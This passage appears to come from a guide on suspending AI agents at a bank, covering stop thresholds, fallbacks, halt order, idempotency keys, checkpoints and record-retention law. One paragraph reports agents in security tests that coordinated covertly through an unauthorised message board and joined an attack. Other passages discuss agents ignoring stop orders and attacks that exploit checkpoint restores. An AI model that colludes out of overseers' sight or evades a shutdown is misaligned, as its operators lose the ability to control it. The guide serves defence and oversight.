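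If the fault is real and the agent keeps running, it will make 600 decisions and spoil 60 of them, at a cost of $30,000. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, continuing costs an average of $30,000 × *p*. Stopping costs $5,250 either way, so it is cheaper when *p* is above 5,250 ÷ 30,000, or 17.5%. The bank should therefore suspend the agent even if it is 80% sure that nothing is wrong.

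The length of the investigation hardly affects the threshold, because a longer one raises both costs together. But the threshold rises to about 44% if each spoiled decision costs $200, and falls to about 4% if each costs $2,000.

Human approval might cost less than both options. If reviewing the 600 decisions costs $2,000 and reviewers catch 80% of the spoiled ones, the average cost is $2,000 + $6,000 × *p*. Approval is then the cheapest of the three options when *p* is between about 8% and 54%. If reviewers catch only 30%, approval is never the cheapest. On these figures, they have to catch at least 38% for approval to be the cheapest option at some value of *p*.

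The comparison assumes that the replacement staff make no mistakes and that customers lose nothing by waiting. The $500 has to include the customers' losses as well as the bank's, or the bank will save money at their expense. An average can also hide a small chance of an enormous loss, as it would have at Knight.

Some matters do not belong in the calculation at all:

- **Unlawful discrimination.** The bank must judge whether it has reason to suspect it, but the price of extra staff has no place in that judgement.
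- **Serious harm to people.** A health plan cannot set a patient's missed treatment against its overtime bill. In the EU, the AI Act's duty to suspend will also cover such cases once it takes effect.
- **Orders from a court or regulator.** The bank has to comply even if it is certain that the agent works.
- **Duties that continue during a suspension.** The bank cannot save money by missing a legal deadline or by sending out payments without checks that the law requires.

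The law can limit how a bank stops an AI system. The bank should first rule out every option that breaches a duty or risks serious harm, and then compare the drawbacks of the rest.

### The fallback and the time it has

Duffus and May argue that a kill switch is of no practical use if managers are unwilling to disable a failing system because essential work would stop with it. They list manual processing, fixed rules, a reduced service and alternative systems as possible fallbacks. The hypothetical bank would probably need several. Staff could take over the disputes, a simple scoring formula could handle small loans, and the ordinary payment software could send payments after a person releases them. Each fallback needs enough trained people and must not depend on the same model as the agent.

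UK regulators have a method for deciding how quickly a fallback must work. Banks, insurers and certain other firms must identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, meaning the maximum tolerable disruption. The tolerance always includes a length of time and may include other measures, such as the number of interrupted transactions. The firm's board must approve it. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026) notes that the transition period for these rules ended in March 2025.

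Suppose the bank's tolerance for disruption to outgoing payments is four hours. The tolerance applies to the service, whether the bank's agent, its staff or its supplier caused the delay. If payments stop as soon as the bank suspends the agent and staff need 90 minutes to take over, the bank has two and a half hours to spare. If staff need six hours, the bank cannot suspend the agent without exceeding its tolerance, and it should find this out well before it needs to suspend the agent.

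A firm may need two tolerances for one service because the PRA looks at the firm's own soundness, protection for insurance customers and financial stability, while the FCA looks at intolerable harm to customers and risks to markets. In a PRA example, a firm that holds securities for clients judges that six hours of disruption would harm the clients and eight would threaten the firm. *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*, by the law firm HFW, lists distinct tolerances for consumer harm among the areas where the FCA wanted improvement.

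Unlike the cost comparison, an impact tolerance does not depend on how likely a disruption is. The PRA tells firms to assume that the disruption has happened, whatever its cause. This makes the tolerance a useful check on the 17.5% threshold, which depends on someone's guess about whether the fault is real. But the PRA accepts that a firm may decide not to resume a service within the time it set, because continuing can do more harm than suspending, for example when the firm cannot be sure that its data are correct.

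### Rehearsing the stop

The FCA's *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* requires firms to test whether they can stay within their tolerances during severe but plausible disruptions. The PRA mentions paper exercises, simulations and tests on live systems. A paper exercise can reveal that nobody has the deputy's phone number, but not whether revoking the agent's access stops payments.

Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, goes further, telling American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production "isn't a control". The PRA is more cautious about live tests, saying they should not create a material risk of disruption. Knight's experience also shows the risk. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster recovery test, and on the Monday one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data to quote prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

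Both concerns are reasonable, and a small live test can meet them. The bank could have the agent send one-dollar payments between the bank's own accounts, suspend it without warning the shift and see what happens. It should set the pass criteria beforehand, for instance:

- The deputy, with the owner unavailable, gives the order within five minutes of the trigger.
- The payment system receives no new instructions from the agent from one minute after the order. Staff measure this at the payment system, since the agent's own dashboard may be wrong.
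- Within 30 minutes, staff produce a list of every action under way and every queued decision.
- The fallback releases the most urgent payments within its time limit, with none missing and none sent twice.
- Before normal work resumes, a second person confirms that all test data and temporary permissions are gone.

The drill should count as failed if any one of these fails, because the same wages could still be paid twice after a perfect stop. The bank should repeat the drill after a change to the model, the agent's tools or the kill switch.

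The PRA also wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance. For this bank, one might be a suspected intrusion on the last working day of the month, when wages are due, the supplier is not answering and the staff who know the manual process are on leave. The board then has to decide whether it can accept exceeding its tolerance in that scenario and, if it does, explain why to the supervisor.

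## Dealing with actions already under way

An agent is nearly always partway through something when the order to suspend it arrives. How staff carry out the order affects how many payments and messages end up with an unknown outcome. Halting the agent quickly but in the wrong sequence can leave more of these than taking slightly longer to do it in the right one.

### The order of work

For most suspensions, a sensible order is:

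1. Close the intake, so that the agent receives no new cases.
2. Halt scheduled jobs and *sub-agents*, which are further agents that the main one has started to do part of its work.
3. Withdraw the agent's permission to begin outside actions such as payments, while keeping a way to look up, cancel and refund those it has already begun.
4. Let chosen steps reach a safe point within a fixed time, then cut off whatever access the agent has left.
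5. Reconcile, which means comparing the agent's records with those of outside systems to learn what happened.

Everything except the reconciliation can be done within a minute, and software can do much of it automatically. If the bank suspects an intruder, it should not let the agent finish anything.

The first step is to stop new work from reaching the agent, because staff cannot count unfinished work while more is arriving. New work may come from a shared inbox, other software and the agent's own failed tasks, which come back for another try. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) describes a design in which fixed rules check every payment an agent proposes, and reject those that fail or send them back to the agent for revision. With the agent off, the returned payments would land in a queue that nobody reads, so the bank has to redirect them to staff.

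Scheduled jobs are easy to miss because they are idle when the halt begins. Some halts also end automatically. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a software layer that checks each step of an agent's work and can interrupt it. It can, for example, pause the agent with an optional time limit, after which the agent resumes. This is convenient in normal operation, but an agent paused at 9:55 for 20 minutes could be working again at 10:15 unless someone clears the timer.

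Sub-agents need their own halt, because withdrawing the parent's permissions may not affect them. In Tallam's design, a sub-agent can never have more authority than its parent held when it delegated the work. If at 10:00 the bank withdraws the parent's permission to make payments, a sub-agent that started at 9:50 can still make them until its own permission expires or someone narrows it. Every permission in the design has an expiry time, so a forgotten sub-agent eventually loses its authority.

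Agents may also cooperate in ways nobody planned. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that in OpenAI's July 2026 security tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These were research models, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an ordinary bank agent would act, but the article's remedy, a "stand-down drill", would suit a bank too. The firm tells the agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that none of them can still reach any system.

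No settled standard exists for handling actions already under way when an AI system is suspended. The latest Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is an international agenda for AI safety research with a companion report on managing agents. It leaves the question of how to retire an agent to future work, including how to revoke credentials and end sub-agents and background tasks. A bank has to test the order of these steps on its own systems.

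### Keeping the ability to cancel and refund

Suppose an agent schedules a $60,000 payment at 9:40 to go out at midnight, and at 10:00 the bank deletes the agent's account on the payment system. The payment is still due to go out, but the system may accept a cancellation only from the account that created it. Staff then spend the afternoon getting the account restored so they can cancel the payment. The same problem can arise with a refund that has to refer to the original transaction.

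The bank can avoid this by separating permission to act from permission to repair, as Tallam's design does. In that design, a rule that authorises an action with outside effects also authorises a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the earlier one, if the conditions for the original no longer hold. However, an agent the bank has just decided not to trust is a poor choice to hold that permission, because a refund is also a payment and an intruder could use it to send money out.

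A separate recovery account that only staff can use solves most of this problem. It should be able to look up and cancel the agent's payments and issue refunds against a recorded original payment, with a second person approving each refund. The bank can then revoke all of the agent's access at once, and staff can still cancel or refund its payments. But the bank has to create the account in advance and check that the payment system accepts cancellations from it.

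### Enforcing the halt from outside the agent

Telling an agent to stop is the simplest way to halt it, but also the least reliable. An agent consists of a model, which chooses what to do, and a *harness*, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security News Wire points out that an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can still use its tools. A faulty agent might misread the instruction, an agent under an intruder's control might ignore it, and a long-running agent might lose it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says important constraints could disappear when software compresses the record of an agent's earlier work, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

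Under the Singapore Consensus's principle of *interruptibility*, people should always have a safe way to pause or stop an agent, redirect it and reverse what it has done, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Developers should therefore build the controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the system it runs on. Bengio and colleagues' examples include Huawei's HarmonyOS, which forbids agents to disable the "back" key or the function that ends a process. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority similarly recommends running kill switches on a separate control layer. Most of these examples are published company and government policies and designs, which are good evidence that developers agree on the aim but much weaker evidence that the controls work.

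A stop button is not enough to "reverse" an agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary, and this may be the firm using the agent, the platform provider or both. A bank that runs an agent on a supplier's cloud should divide this work in the contract. The supplier may be able to restore a file that the agent changed, but the bank has to ask for a payment to be returned. Nobody can reverse every action at any point, and Bengio and colleagues warn that some may be irreversible.

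The NCSC's more practical advice is that a firm should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. It appeared in a blog post on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The methods of doing this have different effects. Breaking the agent's link to the model prevents it from deciding on new steps, but the harness may still carry out steps already queued. Cutting its network access prevents it from reaching the payment system, but it may keep changing files in its own environment. Ending its process does not stop a second copy running elsewhere.

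Turner also reports a suggestion to pass the agent's requests through a *proxy*, an intermediary that adds the password so that the agent never sees it. This would make suspension easier, because the bank could withdraw all those passwords at once by closing the proxy, without hunting for copies. If the bank also protects the proxy's log from changes, as the NCSC recommends for logs in general, staff have a record of the agent's requests that the agent did not write.

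### Halting at once or at a safe point

The NCSC wants firms to be *able* to halt an agent immediately, which doesn't mean they should always do so. A *safe point* is a moment when the agent has no outside request awaiting an answer and its records are up to date. Tallam divides an agent's work into seven points at which software can intervene, including choosing a tool, filling in the details of a request, sending it, receiving the reply and sealing the record. Halting the agent before it sends the request leaves nothing unfinished outside the bank, and halting it after the reply is on record leaves a known result, but halting it between those two points causes problems.

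The Tuesday example shows how much a few seconds can matter. Suppose the agent began its batch of 140 payments 25 seconds before ten. It sends six every five seconds, and the payment system takes five seconds to confirm each one. By 10:00:00 the agent has sent 30 payments and received 24 confirmations. The bank then has three choices:

- **Cut the connection completely.** The bank loses the six confirmations that are on their way.
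- **Block new requests but accept replies for a few more seconds.** If the payment system is working, the bank has 30 confirmed payments and none in doubt by about 10:00:05.
- **Let the agent finish the batch.** This also leaves nothing in doubt, but the agent sends the other 110 payments in about a minute and a half, and the bank is suspending it because it has been paying people twice.

Blocking requests while accepting replies is the best of these options for single payments. It works even if the bank suspects an intruder, as long as the replies go to the proxy or some other record that the agent cannot alter.

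The choice is harder when a job has several steps. An agent that moves $5,000 between a customer's two accounts might take the money from one and then add it to the other. Halting it between those steps would leave the customer $5,000 short. The bank could let the agent finish if the remaining step is short and known in advance, and if leaving it undone would do more harm than the agent is likely to do by finishing. A credit assessment does not meet these conditions, because a half-assessed application can wait an hour. If the bank no longer trusts the agent at all, staff should complete the transfer themselves.

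### Four classes of action

Once the agent has stopped, staff can sort everything it was doing into four classes.

| Class | Effect of halting the agent | What staff do next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sent | Prevents the action, unless another system can release it | Check that it is still needed, then do it another way or drop it | A payment in the agent's own queue |
| Sent but unconfirmed | None | Find out what happened before repeating or abandoning it | A payment instruction with no reply |
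| Complete and reversible | None | Keep it or take a compensating action | A transfer between two accounts at the same bank |
| Complete and irreversible | None | Limit the harm and tell the people affected | An email with one customer's records, sent to another |

Halting the agent helps directly only with the first class. Gulf News likewise points out that preventing further changes to customer records does not correct the ones the agent has already made.

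The commit point separates actions that have been sent from those that have not. Tallam places it where the agent's request crosses the system's boundary and becomes visible outside or difficult to offset. An action blocked before then needs no repair. Payments have a second boundary at settlement, when the money moves with what Davidovic and Tourpe call "irrevocable legal finality". Between sending and settlement, halting the agent does not stop the payment, but a cancellation may still work. That period might last a second for an instant payment and fourteen hours for one that the agent scheduled for midnight. Staff should first try to cancel the large payments that will settle soonest.

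Davidovic and Tourpe propose separating an agent's decisions from the execution of payments, with fixed rules controlling what passes from one to the other. During a suspension, the bank could then hold payments at that point without the agent's help. But they present this as a design principle, and existing systems may not follow it, so a bank has to check whether its own payment software has such a point.

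Reversibility is often a matter of degree. Tallam also uses a middle category, "partially compensable", and wants firms to classify actions when they write the agent's rules and require explicit authorisation for any they cannot offset. Staff then have less to work out when they suspend the agent. A cautious bank would classify a payment as reversible only if it can take the money back itself or has an enforceable right to it. A supplier may well return a duplicate payment when asked, but the bank shouldn't rely on that.

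### Idempotency keys

An *idempotency key* is a unique label on a request that lets the receiver recognise and ignore a repeat. Suppose the agent sends a payment request with the key INV-4471 and gets no reply. Staff can resend the request with the same key. If the original arrived, the payment system ignores the repeat; otherwise it makes the payment.

Repeating the request with the same key works only if the payment system supports such keys and still has this one on record. Staff also have to be able to find the key, so the software should save it before the agent sends the request. Tallam lists the key among the information to capture at the commit point, along with the contents of the request and a checkpoint. The repeat also has to go through the same channel, because a clerk who types the payment into a different system creates a new payment, whatever reference number goes in the notes.

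The payment system also cannot use keys to detect two requests for the same invoice if the agent gives them different keys. This could easily have caused the bank's duplicate payments. Bengio and colleagues describe a scheme from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, in which one response to a failure is to retry with a revised plan. An agent that treats a late confirmation as a failure might draft a new request with a new key, and the payment system would have no basis for rejecting it. Deriving the key from the invoice prevents this, because every attempt to pay that invoice then has the same key.

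### Compensating actions and their limits

The *saga* method extends compensation to long jobs by breaking them into a chain of smaller transactions, each with its own compensating action. In a payment dispute, for example, the agent might credit the customer with $400, claim $400 from the merchant's bank, and then close the case. If the bank halts the agent after the claim and decides that the customer was not entitled to the money, staff withdraw the claim and then reverse the credit. They work backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud has suggested similar "undo stacks" for agents, which bundle several actions so that someone can reverse them as a unit.

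Staff need to know exactly which steps the agent completed, or they may reverse something that never happened. Compensating actions can also get lost in transit, so they need idempotency keys too. Otherwise, a bank correcting one duplicate payment could refund it twice.

The method has more serious limits. Some actions have no compensating action. Tallam gives the example of an email, which nobody can unsend. Other actions have one that repairs only part of the harm. If the agent wrongly blocks a payment for a house deposit and the seller accepts another offer, the bank can refund the fees, but the customer has still lost the house. If the agent sends a customer's account details to a stranger, the bank can change the account number, but the stranger still knows the customer's salary.

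Other people and systems may also have acted on the result. Suppose an agent mistakenly raises a customer's credit limit from $2,000 to $10,000, and the customer spends $7,000 before anyone notices. Restoring the old limit puts the customer $5,000 over it. Tallam says compensation is hard when several agents work at the same time, because reversing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others.

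Software for undoing an agent's actions exists but is limited. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a security framework for AI assistants that can pause, resume or stop each agent separately and has a memory buffer for rolling back transactions. Such a buffer might restore the bank's own files, but it cannot make a supplier return money. Tallam's proposal is still mostly a design. Tallam tested the part that decides whether to allow an action, which took a few millionths of a second per decision, but did not evaluate the full system with live agents. Tallam also says that current software falls furthest short of the design on rollback.

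### The bank's 140 payments

Suppose the bank did cut the connection completely at 10:00, so it has 110 unsent payments, 24 confirmed and 6 unconfirmed.

Staff check the payment system's own records to make sure none of the 110 payments has arrived. They then compare the payments with the approved invoices and send the valid ones through the fallback. Staff also have to remove those payments from the agent's queue, or the agent may pay them again when it restarts.

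The 24 confirmed payments went through, but they may still be wrong. Since duplicate payments led to the suspension, staff should check these against the invoices as well. If a supplier has received $15,000 twice, the bank can ask for the money back or agree to deduct it from the next bill.

The six unconfirmed payments are the hardest to deal with. Suppose each is for $20,000, and that four arrived and two did not, but staff don't know this. Resending all six as new payments would pay four recipients twice, at a cost of $80,000. Abandoning all six would leave two recipients short a total of $40,000 that the bank owes them, and one of those payments might cover a small firm's wages.

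Applying one rule to all six payments would be unsafe even with better odds. If each payment had a 90% chance of having arrived, independently of the others, resending none would carry a 47% chance of leaving at least one payment undelivered. Resending all six would almost certainly pay somebody twice. In practice, a network fault might well have stopped all six together, but staff cannot assume that either.

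Staff have to look up each payment by its key or reference number. If the payment system shows it as settled, staff add it to the 24. If it is pending, staff can cancel it or let it continue, depending on whether the bank owes the money. If the system has no record of it, the instruction may still be in a queue between the two systems and could arrive later. Staff can wait until it would have expired, ask the payment system to block it, or resend it with the original key if the system supports keys.

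If staff cannot find out whether a payment went through before the day's last payment run, someone with the authority to decide must choose between the risk of paying twice and the risk of not paying at all. The bank might reasonably resend wages due that day and recover any excess later, but it should wait before resending payment for a supplier's invoice that is not due until Friday. In either case, staff should record that the payment's status was unknown, so that the next shift does not assume it was confirmed.

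### What remains after cancelling trading orders

The EU rule that requires firms to be able to cancel their orders covers only unexecuted orders. Suppose a trading agent is buying 10,000 shares at $50 each and selling futures as it goes to protect the firm if the price falls. When the firm suspends it, the agent has bought 6,000 shares and sold futures against 2,000 of them. It still has one open order to buy the remaining 4,000 shares and another to sell futures against the 4,000 unprotected shares it has already bought.

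If the firm cancels both orders, it keeps 6,000 shares, of which 4,000 are unprotected. A 5% fall in the price would cost it $10,000 on the unprotected shares. If it cancels only the order to buy shares and the futures order goes through, the whole position is protected. But someone has to know which order reduces the risk. The EU rule requires the firm to know who is responsible for each order, but not what the order was for. The agent should therefore record each order's purpose when sending it.

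A cancellation can also arrive too late. The agent's open order might buy another 500 shares before the cancellation reaches the exchange, so staff do not know the firm's position until the exchange has confirmed every cancellation and trade. A trader who relies on the agent's last record and hedges 4,000 shares would leave 500 shares unhedged.

After cancelling orders, the firm must still meet its obligations from completed trades. It has to pay $300,000 for the 6,000 shares on the settlement date. If the agent had sold shares, the firm would have to deliver them. The firm may also have to put up more cash for the futures if the price rises, even though the shares gain value at the same time. If the agent was also arranging the cash, someone else has to take that over before the payment is due.

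The firm can close the position by selling the shares and buying back the futures, but only at the prices available by then. If both have fallen by $1 a share, it loses $6,000 on the shares and gains $2,000 on the futures, before trading costs. Knight Capital faced this problem on a far larger scale in 2012, when it held billions of dollars of positions that it could not remove by cancelling orders. A firm that suspends a trading agent should therefore make sure a human trader still has permission to trade in the same markets, with limits high enough to hedge or close the positions the agent has left.

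## Recording the state of the system and of each case

After a stop, staff have only the records the software saved before or during the halt. The bank's staff could look up the six unconfirmed payments only because the software had saved a key or reference number for each. The bank has to arrange in advance for the software to save everything else it will need.

### What to save

Together with the logs around it, a checkpoint should cover the following:

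| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompts and settings | A different model or prompt may decide the same case differently |
| Conversation and memory | They may contain facts missing from the case file |
| Position in the plan | Staff need to know which steps are complete and which comes next |
| Tool calls (requests to other software), with replies, times and idempotency keys | They separate confirmed actions from those sent without a reply |
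| Pending approvals | Someone has to cancel or renew them |
| Permissions and who delegated them | They establish what the agent could do, and on whose authority |
| Files the agent created or changed | A draft letter may exist nowhere else |
| Source data as the agent saw it | The data may have changed by the time anyone checks |

Banks are probably most likely to neglect recording the data the agent read when it made its decision. If the agent refused an application at 9:58 a.m. after reading a balance of $140, and the applicant's salary arrived at noon, a reviewer at 2 p.m. will see $3,300 and may conclude that the agent misread the account.

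Permissions are also hard to record because, according to Tallam, ordinary authorisation software usually records only the most recent member of a chain of delegation. If a manager gives a task to an agent, which passes part of it to a sub-agent, the log may name only the sub-agent, and an investigator then cannot tell who authorised the work.

### Three uses for the records

The bank needs these records to resume the run, to let a person take over a case, and to prove later what happened, and a single file will rarely serve all three purposes well.

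To continue the run, software needs the exact state in a form it can load, including details no person would want, such as a half-used list of search results. This record becomes less useful within days as the cases change. A clerk who takes over a dispute needs a much shorter record of what the customer claims, what the agent has done or promised, and when the answer is due. An examiner or a court may want to see the original inputs and actions years later, with some assurance that nobody has altered them.

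A bank has reason to keep both checkpoints and summaries. In two years it may no longer run any system that can open the checkpoints, but someone checking the summaries would need the evidence the checkpoints contain.

Tallam's design treats evidence as a separate product and creates a structured record of each decision. The record reveals later tampering and remains useful even if part of it is missing. In tests of the design's core software, Tallam could reconstruct the evidence in every trial, and the tamper detection worked as intended.

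### When to save

The easiest time to save an agent's state is between two actions. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that shuts down an agent's working environment to free up memory and rebuilds it later. It does this only if four conditions hold:

- Software outside the environment holds the conversation and the agent's place in the plan.
- Each action starts afresh, without relying on a program that an earlier action left running.
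- Everything that must survive is in designated folders.
- The current action has ended, along with anything it started, and its outcome is on record.

If the work does not meet these conditions, the system leaves the environment running. A bank could use the same list when choosing or designing an agent, because an agent that meets it should lose little more than the action in progress when someone halts it. But in an emergency, staff will halt the agent even if the fourth condition is not met. The latest checkpoint may then be several steps old, and staff will have to reconstruct the missing steps from the log of tool calls.

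### Taking a consistent snapshot

An agent's state is usually spread over several programs, and the bank cannot copy all of it at the same instant. In the 1985 computer science paper *Distributed Snapshots*, Chandy and Lamport worked out when copies made at different moments still form a consistent record of the whole.

In their example, two programs, P and Q, pass a single token back and forth. At any moment P has the token, Q has it, or it is travelling between them. An observer records P while P has the token. P then sends the token, and the observer records both the link and Q while the token is in transit. The combined record contains two tokens instead of one. The record can also contain no token if the observer records the link before P sends the token and records P afterwards.

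If the token is a $500 payment, an agent restored from the first record could send the payment again when it is already on its way. In the second record, the money has left the account and there is no trace of where it went.

The cause is a mismatch in counting. Let *n* be the number of messages P had sent when the observer recorded P, and *n′* the number P had sent when the observer recorded the link. The records fit together only if *n* = *n′*, and the same has to hold for the messages Q has received. Chandy and Lamport's method achieves this without stopping either program:

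1. P records its own state, then sends a special marker down the link before any further message.
2. If Q has not yet recorded its state when the marker arrives, it does so immediately and records the link as empty.
3. If Q has already recorded its state, it records the link's contents as the messages that arrived after that and before the marker.

The method requires links that deliver every message in order and programs that all follow the rules. A bank can arrange this among its own systems, but it cannot expect another bank's payment software or a merchant's inbox to handle its markers, so it must still reconcile its records with those of outside systems.

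A consistent snapshot can also be the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a snapshot may contain a document that failed validation, or a plan whose assumptions are out of date. If the credit agent began misreading payslips at 9:30, its checkpoint from 9:55 could be consistent but full of wrong incomes. The bank should record which checkpoints passed its checks, so that nobody restores the latest one by default.

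### How a faithful restore goes wrong

The *recovery boundary* is the part of the state that a checkpoint restores, as opposed to what it leaves as it is. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents, and found three kinds of boundary:

- **Framework state** is what the agent's own software keeps, such as the conversation, task progress and pending steps. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save this but not the agent's working files.
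- **Workspace state** is mainly those files. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, save it, but not running programs. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.
- **Operating-system state** covers a whole virtual machine, including its files, memory and running programs. E2B, which rents out isolated machines for agents, can save all of this in one snapshot.

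Wu and colleagues then identified five ways in which an undamaged checkpoint, restored exactly as designed, can leave an agent in a situation that no uninterrupted run would have produced. In a bank, they might look like this:

1. **Missing state.** The agent resumes with a note that it has verified the applicant's income, but the payslip file was outside the checkpoint and has reverted to an older version.
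2. **Mismatched parts.** The restored conversation dates from after the agent corrected a loan offer, and the restored offer from before.
3. **A changed outside world.** A supplier has changed its bank details since the checkpoint.
4. **A different replay.** The agent repeats a fraud check that samples ten transactions. The first sample included a suspicious one, but the second does not.
5. **A forgotten effect.** The checkpoint predates a refund, so the agent has no record of sending it and sends it again.

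To measure how often these failures occur, the researchers ran each of 347 tasks from two public collections on five of the systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each execution with the system's own recovery function and looked for each failure. The table gives the share of executions in which they found each failure. One execution could have several failures.

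| Failure | Framework state (LangGraph, CrewAI) | Workspace state (Hermes, Cline) | Operating-system state (E2B) | All five systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 90% | 78% | 0% | 67% |
| Mismatched parts | 0% | 70% | 0% | 28% |
| Changed outside world | 14% | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| Different replay | 73% | 71% | 50% | 68% |
| Forgotten effect | 3% | 2% | Under 1% | 2% |

Saving more does not always help. The workspace systems restore files that the framework systems leave out, but often to a different moment from the conversation, which is why they do badly on mismatched parts.

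The researchers counted any difference that could make the task fail or change its outcome, so the high figures are not rates of actual harm. They also warn against ranking the systems, because the systems save at different times. CrewAI, for example, had no failures from changes in the outside world because its checkpoints came at the start of a task, before the agent had relied on anything outside.

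The 2% figure for forgotten effects is probably far too low for a bank. The tasks mostly involved programming, databases and a simulated household, and few had lasting effects on outside services, whereas an agent that makes payments has such effects all day. The researchers also checked their detection software's results by hand and found that it had missed about a tenth of these failures.

They also demonstrated three of the failures as deliberate attacks. In one, an agent released software containing malicious code because it relied on a security check it had run on a clean version. In another, it set up email forwarding on a real mailbox, although the user had authorised this only for a test mailbox. In the third, one approval led to two payments. None of the attacks altered a checkpoint, so protecting checkpoints from tampering would not have prevented them.

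Some failures began with vague wording. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on when or where someone read them, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". A note that the customer's balance is "currently" $140 is misleading two days later to both a clerk and the agent. The software should save the time and the account version with the note.

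### Why a complete machine snapshot is not enough

E2B avoided the first two failures because its snapshot captures the machine's files and memory together. But the repeated work turned out differently in half of its executions, and the outside world had changed in 16%.

Restoring a system to an earlier state does not bring back what it has already sent out, a difficulty computer scientists call the *output commit problem*. If the bank snapshots the agent's entire machine at 9:59 on Tuesday and restores it on Thursday, the copy can be exact, but the payments sent at 10:00 have still settled and some of the credit applicants have borrowed elsewhere. The restored machine has no record of these events because its state dates from before they happened.

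Duplicate requests are harder to catch after restoring an agent than after restoring a conventional program. A conventional program restored to the same point will usually send the same request again, so the receiver can recognise the repeat. *ACRFence* (2026) reports experiments in which agents issued different tool calls after a restore, and these got past the duplicate checks. An idempotency key based on the invoice still works after a restore, but one the agent generates for each request offers little protection.

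Changing the order in which the agent acts and records does not solve the problem either. If it sends a payment before recording it, a failure between the two steps leaves the payment unrecorded, and the agent may pay again. If it records the payment first, the same failure leaves a record of a payment that was never sent. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows involving payments, messages and changes to other resources, and interrupted each one between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 of them and recording first in 93. The researchers chose the worst possible moment to interrupt, so these figures do not show how often an ordinary suspension would cause the problem.

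One recommendation is to add safeguards outside the checkpoint, such as idempotency guarantees or a lasting record of effects. A bank could write one log entry before each payment ("about to pay INV-4471") and another after the confirmation, and keep this log where a restore cannot overwrite it. If the system fails between the two entries, staff will see that the second is missing and know which payment to look up, though the log cannot show whether the money moved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems built for agents and finds that none removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services.

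### How long the law requires records

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces. For a credit agent, it gives only the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system works. A log could arguably serve those purposes but omit the replies to the agent's tool calls, which staff would need after a suspension.

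Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the firm's control, so a bank whose supplier holds the logs needs a contractual right to them. The European Commission's *Article 26* states that financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with the records required by financial services law. That law may require them to be kept longer.

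These duties start in December 2027 for credit systems. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already in service by then generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Agents change often, so a bank should not count on this exemption for long.

US credit law already applies and covers more of the file. Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on credit discrimination, requires lenders to keep applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, or generally 12 months for business credit. *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, published by the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), extends this to any other recorded information the lender used to evaluate the application. That probably includes documents an agent fetched and notes it relied on, even if they exist only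 in a checkpoint. The 25 months have not started for a refusal that was still in the queue at 10:00, because nobody has notified the applicant.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.12*, lets a lender keep only the items entered from a written application if its computerised system decides mechanically and only on those items. This suits a scoring formula, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs. It fits badly for an agent that reads bank statements and emails, because the agent uses much more than those items and may decide differently if given the same information again.

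Regulation Z sets a two-year retention period for consumer credit more generally, including disputed credit card charges. The CFPB's *§ 1026.25 Record retention* requires evidence that the bank took the required actions, so the bank must be able to show what it decided and when it answered the customer.

Stockbrokers have stricter rules about the form of the record. The SEC's Rule 17a-3 requires a record of each customer order, whether or not it was executed, including any change or cancellation. Rule 17a-4 sets retention periods of three or six years for most records. Brokers must either store electronic records so that they can't be overwritten or erased, or keep a full audit trail that allows the original to be recreated. An agent's ordinary checkpoint meets neither condition, because the next one may replace it. Each order a broker cancels during a suspension therefore needs its own entry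 in the permanent record.

### Preserving evidence and deleting personal data

A bank that suspends an agent because something went wrong should turn off automatic deletion before it starts investigating. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project, so further work can cause the checkpoint that contains the fault to be deleted. Its checkpoints also leave out files larger than 10 megabytes. Under Regulation B, a lender that knows it is under investigation must also keep the relevant records until the matter ends, even after the 25-month retention period has passed.

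Investigators should work on a copy, because restoring a checkpoint in place can overwrite the state they want to examine. They should also remove its access to outside systems, or the copy might resume making payments.

LangGraph and Cline have the opposite default and keep checkpoints without limit. This helps investigators but can conflict with data protection law. The amended AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force, and the GDPR does not let a firm keep personal data longer than it needs them. A customer's right to deletion has exceptions for records that the law requires and for legal claims. A machine snapshot that the bank kept in case it proved useful is much harder to justify.

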